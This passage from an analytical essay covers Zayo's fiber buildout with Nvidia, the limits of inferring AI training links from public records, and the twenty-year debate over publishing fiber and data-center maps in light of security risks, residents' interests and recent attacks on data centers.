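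In August, Zayo revealed that it was working with Nvidia. A Zayo spokesperson told Casper (2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*) that Nvidia is a customer with no ownership stake. Nvidia will have "significant access" to capacity on both the new and the expanded routes. Zayo will own and operate the network and offer the remaining capacity to other customers. The August announcement describes the program as more than 8,000 miles of new long-haul fiber, which is not the same as 8,000 miles of new routes.

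The program has about 1,875 strands per route mile on average. The 6-petabit link in Epoch AI's example would need only 240 strands, or about 13% of that. Such a large cable therefore doesn't show that a particular customer needs all of it. Carriers have good reason to install more strands than they need at first, because digging costs much more than fiber. Epoch AI puts installation at about $53,000 per kilometer and the material for 120 pairs at about $6,700.

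Published lists of Zayo's new routes have changed. The table compares the routes Zayo planned in January 2025 with those it announced in April 2026 and those listed in Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*.

| New route | Zayo, January 2025 | Zayo, April 2026 | Data Center Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas–Reno | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Columbus–Indianapolis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
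| Atlanta–Ashburn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago–Columbus | Yes | No | No |
| Minneapolis–Chicago | Yes | No | No |
| Dallas–Austin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Denver–Chicago | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kansas City–Omaha | No | Yes | No |
| Omaha–Chicago | No | No | Yes |

Zayo may have changed its plans between April and August, when the number of expanded corridors also rose from nine to ten, or Data Center Frontier may have made a mistake. A route missing from a later list is not necessarily canceled, because the program with Nvidia is only part of Zayo's construction.

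Three of the six new routes and four of the nine overbuilds in the April list were already in Zayo's January 2025 plan. Zayo said then that it had chosen the locations based on expected data center growth, available power and existing capacity shortages. These routes therefore reflect a forecast of general demand at least as much as the needs of the customer Zayo announced later. The list doesn't show that Nvidia, or an AI developer using Nvidia's chips, asked Zayo to connect any particular pair of cities.

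### From a carrier's route to a training link

SemiAnalysis places a group of Google's AI campuses in Omaha, and Zayo has announced a new fiber route to the city, but that isn't enough to conclude that Google will use the route to link its campuses for training. Zayo has named Nvidia as a customer for the program, while Google trains Gemini on its own chips. The route's other end is also unclear, since Zayo's April list has it running to Kansas City and Data Center Frontier's has it running to Chicago.

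Matches like this are bound to occur by chance. Zayo's April list of 15 new and expanded routes covers 21 cities, including many of the country's largest, and Zayo chose the locations partly because it expected data centers there. An AI campus near one of these cities is therefore unsurprising, whether or not its owner rents fiber from Zayo.

The evidence gets weaker with each step from the carrier's route to the training link. There is good evidence that Zayo is building between two cities, because the company says so and construction normally leaves permits and other public records. Amplifiers also leave traces. Long-distance fiber needs an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers, according to Patel and colleagues, and Data Center Frontier reports that Zayo has 13 amplifier sites on a 622-mile route between Oregon and Nevada, about one every 70 kilometers. An amplifier site can confirm a route's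 path, but it doesn't show who uses the fiber.

Identifying who uses a fiber strand normally takes an announcement or a contract, since leases rarely appear in public records. Sales figures can narrow the possibilities a little. Data Center Frontier cites a Zayo report in which carriers and the largest cloud companies made 95% of long-haul fiber purchases from Zayo. A large cloud company is therefore a plausible guess for any new strand, but the buyer may instead be a carrier that resells the capacity, which makes the final user harder to identify.

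Even when a customer and its route are known, the customer may not have a link between two particular campuses. Zayo's announcements name cities, and a campus may be many miles outside one. The customer needs local fiber at both ends, which it may get from another carrier or build itself. Even if the campuses are linked, the link may carry only backups or users' requests, not training traffic.

Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of each of four things: that a company leases strands on a route, that the strands continue to a campus at one end, that they continue to another campus at the other end, and that the company uses them for training. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four are right is

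0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The complete link is then more likely to be wrong than right, even though each step seemed fairly safe. Real judgments are not fully independent, and a good document can settle several of them at once. Microsoft's statement about Atlanta and Wisconsin settles that the link exists and what it is intended for, but the route still has to be guessed.

To measure the error in such guesses, researchers would have to test them on private links whose routes and users are already known. They would predict each route from public information alone, then count how often they had the right corridor and the right company. In the nearest comparison, Bozkurt and colleagues checked the InterTubes map against AT&T's published signal travel times. But only the companies involved can normally measure travel times on a private link between AI campuses.

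Public records can rule out some routes for the link between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the sites were connected. In April 2026, Zayo was still building its six new routes or preparing to start, so the link can't have depended on any that were unfinished then. It could have used Zayo's older fiber, another carrier's or Microsoft's own.

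## 2003 to 2026: arguments over publishing the maps

Better fiber maps would make it easier to work out the route of a private link, but Americans have argued for more than twenty years over whether anyone should publish them. On July 8, 2003, The Washington Post ran a front-page story about a student's map that the newspaper had agreed not to print.

### Sean Gorman's dissertation

The student was Sean Gorman, a doctoral candidate at George Mason University in Virginia. Blumenfeld (2003), in *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*, reported that Gorman had mapped American businesses by sector, added the fiber network to the map and used mathematical formulas to look for critical links. He had started mapping the internet as a master's student to study its economic effects. After September 11, 2001, he and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, began studying how the network would hold up under attack.

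Gorman and his fellow researchers showed the map to technology chiefs from the country's largest financial companies. When one click on a cable running into a Manhattan office brought up the names of 25 telecommunications providers, the executives suggested stopping the researchers from leaving the building with the laptop. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said Gorman should get his grade and then burn the dissertation. Brenton Greene of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) praised the research but recommended against distributing it openly, comparing the project to a cookbook for exploiting the country's vulnerabilities.

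The government could not classify the work. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, said in a radio interview published by WNYC Studios that classification applies only to government information, with an exception for nuclear weapons. But officials had other kinds of influence. Greene was helping Gorman's research center get federal funding, and Kathleen Sullivan, the dean of Stanford Law School, told Blumenfeld that the government uses such money to discourage speech it could not constitutionally forbid. The university imposed its own security rules. When the project's computer crashed, the researchers froze the hard drive, smashed it and rubbed magnets over the pieces.

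George Mason University announced in August 2003 that meetings with officials and companies had produced guidelines on what to publish. According to Rappaport, in *On the Map*, Gorman assured DHS that he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. Gorman received his doctorate in 2004 and later co-founded a mapping company whose main clients included DHS. DHS evidently objected to who might see the map, since it was willing to pay for similar work.

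Michael Vatis, a former head of the government's infrastructure protection center, saw a real danger in publishing because attackers could learn of a weakness before anyone had fixed it. But he did not think secrecy would work in the long run. The banks' reaction gives his second point some support. At a private demonstration, their executives were surprised at how much their systems depended on one another, and they planned a joint exercise with the telecommunications industry for that summer. This shows that such a map can help the people who rely on a network, but not that everyone needs to see it.

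### What combining records adds

Each record behind Gorman's map was already available to somebody, so the objection was to combining them. Blumenfeld wrote that Gorman had used public material from the internet, but the university said he and Schintler had also bought data from companies. A stolen copy of the map would have saved an attacker years of work and perhaps some money.

The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in a 1989 privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked for the FBI's compiled record of one man's arrests and convictions. The Court let the FBI withhold it, even though each entry might be open to the public at some courthouse, because a single summary would expose the man far more than scattered files did. The ruling covers files the government holds and does not stop researchers from compiling public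 records themselves.

Aftergood doubted that withholding the dissertation would make much difference, since anyone looking for a vulnerable target could find one without it. He is probably right about individual buildings, because people who live near a data center usually know where it is. In December 2026, after an Iranian threat against data centers in the Middle East, some Americans replied on social media by posting the locations of data centers near their homes and joking that Iran should hit those too. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one post that included the building's floor area.

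Gorman's map could also reveal dependencies that no single record showed, such as many companies relying on the same cable. The argument about combining records is therefore much stronger for fiber than for a list of buildings. It is also stronger for small groups of attackers than for governments with their own satellites and intelligence services, which gain little from a published map because they can do most of the compiling themselves.

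Compiling public data on infrastructure has become easier since 2003. GCN, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the InterTubes map of US long-haul fiber took four years to make. Civitar's *Data center map with free, cited impact reports* uses AI to gather public data on any US data center and produces a summary in about a minute. Much of that data comes from ready-made environmental datasets, so the task is far easier than tracing conduits through court documents. But as such tools improve, withholding a finished map will keep the information from others for less time, because they can make their own map from the same records.

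### InterTubes in a restricted repository

In 2015, Durairajan and colleagues printed a picture of the map in their InterTubes paper and released the data through PREDICT, a DHS-backed repository that GCN describes as open to government and private-sector researchers. Readers of the paper could see the general pattern of the routes but needed access to the repository to study individual conduits.

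Paul Barford, one of the researchers, said the team wanted "to help improve security by improving knowledge." In New America's *First Detailed Public Map of U.S. Internet Backbone Could Make It Stronger* (2015), Tim Maurer, who worked on cybersecurity at a Washington think tank, argued more broadly that policymakers were debating the internet with very little data and that the map would help.

David Wetherall, who had helped create the Rocketfuel system for mapping routers, wrote in a review quoted by GCN that the map was "not convincing as an assessment of risks due to shared physical infrastructure." It showed only conduits between cities, leaving out wireless and satellite links, and he thought it would be hard to judge risk without other kinds of data.

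This is a serious objection to ranking conduits by danger. If 18 carriers share a conduit, the harm from a cut depends on how much traffic each carrier has there and whether it can reroute that traffic, and the map shows neither. The objection is weaker against the simpler finding that carriers share conduits. A customer who bought lines from two carriers as a precaution would want to know that, even without an estimate of the total harm. Wetherall's point also weakens the case for restricting the map, because the missing information would limit an attacker's planning.

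Outside researchers could still check the InterTubes map despite its restricted release. Bozkurt and colleagues got conduit lengths from the InterTubes team and used them to show that the map omitted AT&T from at least one conduit. Openly published maps have had to use less precise data, which is why iGDB shows road routes instead of the exact paths in Internet Atlas.

### What US law keeps confidential

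Companies and agencies hold information that would settle many disputes about these maps, and several federal rules keep it confidential. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily give DHS details of its infrastructure. DHS and any state or local governments that receive the details from it must then withhold them from public records requests. The protection covers only what the company submitted, so if a city's road permit shows the same cable, anyone can still obtain the permit and publish the route.

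The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid, withholds engineering and design details that could help someone plan an attack. This protection doesn't cover information that simply gives a facility's general location. People who need the protected details can apply for access and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The same distinction applied to a data center would protect the design of its substation but leave public the fact that the substation exists.

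Telecommunications carriers must report major outages to the Federal Communications Commission. The public could once read these reports, but in 2004 the commission made them presumptively confidential after DHS warned that they could help terrorists. Since 2022, state agencies have been able to apply for access. The restriction makes it harder to study shared infrastructure, because outage reports would be an obvious place to look for the known building failures that Sahoo and Acharya needed to test their warning about shared facilities.

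Secrecy agreements with local governments affect residents more directly. A data center developer may ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement before telling them who will use the site or how much power and water the site will need. The agreement cannot override a state's public records law, but these laws often exempt trade secrets, and residents cannot request documents about a project they don't know about.

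When The Oregonian newspaper asked how much water Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used, the city refused to disclose the figure, calling it a trade secret. The district attorney ordered its release, and the city sued to block the order. The city settled in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city had been protecting Google's commercial interests, and the figure would have been of little use to an attacker.

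### Residents, customers and treaty inspectors

Several public maps now try to give residents this kind of information. Civitar reports on noise, heat, air, groundwater and four other subjects for each site, and takes no position on any project. More Than Just Parks' *Data Center Tracker* measures how far each site is from protected public land and emails residents about new projects nearby. It sides more openly with opponents, describing proposed sites as the ones "where the fight still is."

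The two maps differ a good deal in what they contain:

| | Civitar | More Than Just Parks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating or "active" | 1,541 | 909 |
| Under construction | No separate count | 429 |
| Proposed | 297 | 844 |
| Total | 1,838 | 2,182 |

Neither map is complete. Civitar has more active sites than the other map's operating sites and construction projects combined, but far fewer proposals. Both include data centers of every kind, so someone looking for AI training sites would still have to do the work Epoch AI does to identify them.

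The residents' case for publication is strongest while a project is only a proposal, because they can still influence the decision. Secrecy agreements also do the most harm at this stage. More Than Just Parks adds a site to its map only after finding a public record of it, so the map omits any project that an agreement keeps out of the records.

Customers who want to check that their backup routes are separate have a weaker case for a fully public map. A company with lines from two carriers can ask both for their routes under a nondisclosure agreement and compare them privately. But a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get this information, and a carrier that leases fiber may not know exactly where that fiber runs. After Cyclone Gabrielle, even carriers found that supposedly separate paths shared physical risks.

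Researchers and governments want figures on AI capacity that do not come from AI companies. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that insiders have a lot of proprietary data, while most people discussing AI's future do not. Public data could also help verify an international agreement on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes locating AI chips by combining supply chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence agencies, open-source research, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers.

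Public maps could do only a small part of that job. The proposal would ban groups of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, but open satellite searches become unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The maps would matter most to countries that have no spy satellites and would otherwise have to take the word of the United States or China. Published maps would help these countries for the same reason they help weaker attackers, so it is hard to make them useful only to the countries.

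### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks provide some evidence about the risk, but little about the role of maps. Drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026 and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Landymore writes that Iran has struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and that these were not AI sites. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) reports that data centers in Russia and Ukraine have also been hit. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 30 a senior Iranian official threatened US-linked AI data centers in the region if the United States attacked Iran again.

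A military that can send drones to a building in another country can probably find the building without public maps. The maps might save it some effort, but removing them would probably not stop a strike.

In the United States, some of the violence has targeted people at their homes, which a map of data centers would not have helped anyone find. In April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that the attacker left a message under the doormat reading "No Data Centers." That month, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man over an alleged firebomb attack on the home of an AI company's chief executive.

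In Mesa, Arizona, prosecutors allege that a man broke into a substation in June 2026 and set off a homemade bomb, which badly burned him and caused nearly $148,000 in damage. The substation supplies a nearby data center. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) does not report how he chose the site or whether he meant to harm the data center. In Nepal, demonstrators set fire to a non-AI data center in Kathmandu, disrupting internet access across the country, according to The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats. A crowd in the same city would have had little need for an international database to find it.

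Nothing in these cases suggests that a public map helped an attacker, but the cases are few and investigators may never learn how someone picked a target, so they can't prove that maps are harmless.

Police concern about attacks can also make mapping look suspicious. In December 2025, an intelligence center run by the Philadelphia police warned in a bulletin that extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centers. Sledge and Biddle, who obtained the bulletin, report in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) that the center acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack sites in the area. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that US bulletins have listed photography among suspicious behaviors. Yet outsiders learned from photographs taken from an airplane how many gas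 turbines xAI had installed in Memphis.

The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that governments should disclose data centers' energy and water demands as part of their response to anti-tech extremism. It cites the West Point analysis, which warns that treating lawful opponents as extremists could convince some of them that peaceful protest is pointless. This is plausible, especially since *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes local officials receiving threats and police arresting residents at public meetings. But the Counter Extremism Project gives no example of disclosure preventing violence.

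### Delays, coarser maps and restricted access

Publishers can also release part of what they know, and the cost of doing so depends on who needs the map.

One option is to delay publication. A delay of several months would leave a historical record of AI capacity mostly intact, but forecasters would have to work with older data. Residents would lose the most, since they might not see a project on a map until after the council had voted on it. The security benefit would be small, because data centers stay where they are for years and conduits rarely go out of use. Delay works better for protecting temporary business secrets, such as how quickly a company is building.

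A map that named only the county would also fail to hide a large campus for long, since Epoch AI needed little more than that to find Amazon's in Mississippi. Neighbors could not use such a map to judge the noise, and other researchers would find it harder to check the estimate against the right building. Blurring a fiber map hides more, because buried cable does not show up in satellite images. But it also hides whether two cables share a conduit, which a customer with a backup line wants to know.

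Restricted access, as with PREDICT, makes more sense for exact fiber routes. Relatively few people need them, mainly carriers, large customers and researchers. The check by Bozkurt and colleagues also shows that useful criticism is possible without full publication. But someone has to decide who qualifies for access, and a reporter or a residents' group may not. Readers also have to trust research they cannot reproduce.

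A publisher can also divide the information by type, as Gorman did with his separate report. For a data center, it could publish the building's location, total power, water use and emissions but withhold details of its electrical design. Residents would still have most of the information they need. Researchers would lose more if officials withheld too much, because they use technical details in permits, such as those for the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site, to test their estimates.
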